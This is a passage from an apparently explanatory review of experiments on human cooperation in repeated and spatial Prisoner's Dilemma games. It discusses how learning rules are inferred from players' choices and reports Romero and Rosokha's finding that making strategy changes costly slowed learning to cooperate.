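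This fits Binmore's view that experience brings people closer to the equilibrium. But it does not explain the steady cooperation in Rand and colleagues' experiments. Defectors there had no significant advantage above the threshold, so a player who learned only from payoffs would have had little reason to change.

### Inferring rules from actions

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* examined three experiments on grids and found no significant evidence for imitate-the-best or pairwise comparison. All three datasets supported moody conditional cooperation. Grujić and Lenaerts later found that players did respond to earnings, but that this response could not be detected from the overall level of cooperation. They also found the moody pattern in both their treatments, so the same choices can be consistent with more than one rule.

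A good fit shows that people could have followed a rule, but other rules may fit just as well. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explained the Aragon data by moody conditional cooperation, whereas *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits them with a model in which players weigh selfishness against conformity to a norm. To choose between such rules, experimenters need situations in which the rules predict different actions, and these can be rare. In the German experiment, only 45 of 5,760 decisions were made by a cooperator among four other cooperators.

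Averages can also suggest a rule that nobody follows. Suppose half the players always defect and the other half always match the majority of their neighbours. When most neighbours cooperate, 50% of the players cooperate, and when most neighbours defect, none do. In a model of a single typical player, that player would respond weakly to the majority, although every real player either follows it completely or ignores it. Van den Berg and colleagues make a similar point about a study in 14 Indian villages. The study found no support for copying either the majority or the successful, but the villages could have contained some people who copied the majority and others who copied the successful.

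Short games add to the uncertainty. Cooperation among the German students was still changing when their game ended after 25 rounds, and the online games lasted only 15 rounds. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment with competing firms, players moved towards fierce competition over the first 50 rounds and then gradually learned to collude. Nobody knows whether players in longer network games would make a similar reversal. The experiments in Madrid and Aragon were longer, but the same people played first with fixed neighbours and then with changing ones, so what they learned in one part may have affected how they played in the next.

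A more basic difficulty is that players can change their actions without changing their strategies, as tit-for-tat players do when a partner defects. Grujić and colleagues suggest that some apparently random switches in these experiments were deliberate attempts to restore or exploit cooperation.

### Making strategy changes costly

Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, avoided part of this difficulty by having players write down their strategies. Students at Purdue University built sets of if-then rules, such as "if we both cooperated last round, cooperate", which then determined their actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one partner. After each round there was a 98% chance of another, so a game lasted 50 rounds on average. The students were meant to play ten games each, with different partners.

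All players could revise their rules for free before each game. During a game, one group could still revise them for free, while the other had to pay 250 points each time they unlocked their rules. Each player earned 38 points a round when both cooperated and 25 when both defected. A player whose change moved the pair from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would therefore have recovered the fee in about 20 rounds.

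The researchers recruited 138 students but analysed only the 74 who correctly answered all ten questions in a quiz about the software. These students knew that their partners had also passed.

| | Changes free | Changes costly |
|---|---|---|
| Times a player unlocked the rules, per game | 2.37 | 0.18 |
| Cooperation in games 1–5 | 36% | 23% |
| Cooperation in games 6–10 | 57% | 27% |
| Cooperation in the first round, games 1–5 | 55% | 52% |
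| Cooperation in the first round, games 6–10 | 71% | 53% |

The two groups were about equally willing to cooperate in the first round of the early games. Cooperation then rose significantly among players who could make changes for free, but not among those who had to pay. The share of players whose rule was to cooperate after mutual cooperation rose from 39% to 66% when changes were free, and from 44% to 50% when players had to pay.

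Romero and Rosokha conclude that people learn to cooperate by experimenting within a game. Someone stuck in mutual defection can try cooperating for a few rounds and see whether the partner responds. If each attempt costs 250 points, fewer people will try, and their partners will have fewer chances to respond. Players who had to pay still unlocked their rules 64 times, so some of them thought a change was worth the price.

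This is compatible with the result that skipping revisions at random does not affect which strategy selection favours, because that result concerns players who copy others in a population and have unlimited time. The students had at most ten games. Those who had to pay made fewer than two changes each during play in the whole experiment, while the others averaged more than two per game. The cost may have prevented those who faced it from learning to cooperate, or only slowed their learning.

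The experiment also provides little evidence about people who keep a strategy because they are satisfied with it. The fee applied equally to players who wanted to abandon cooperation and those who wanted to try it, and most players in both groups began with rules that led to defection. Among players who already cooperated, the fee might have protected cooperation by discouraging them from trying defection. Researchers could test this by introducing the fee only after a pair had cooperated for some time.
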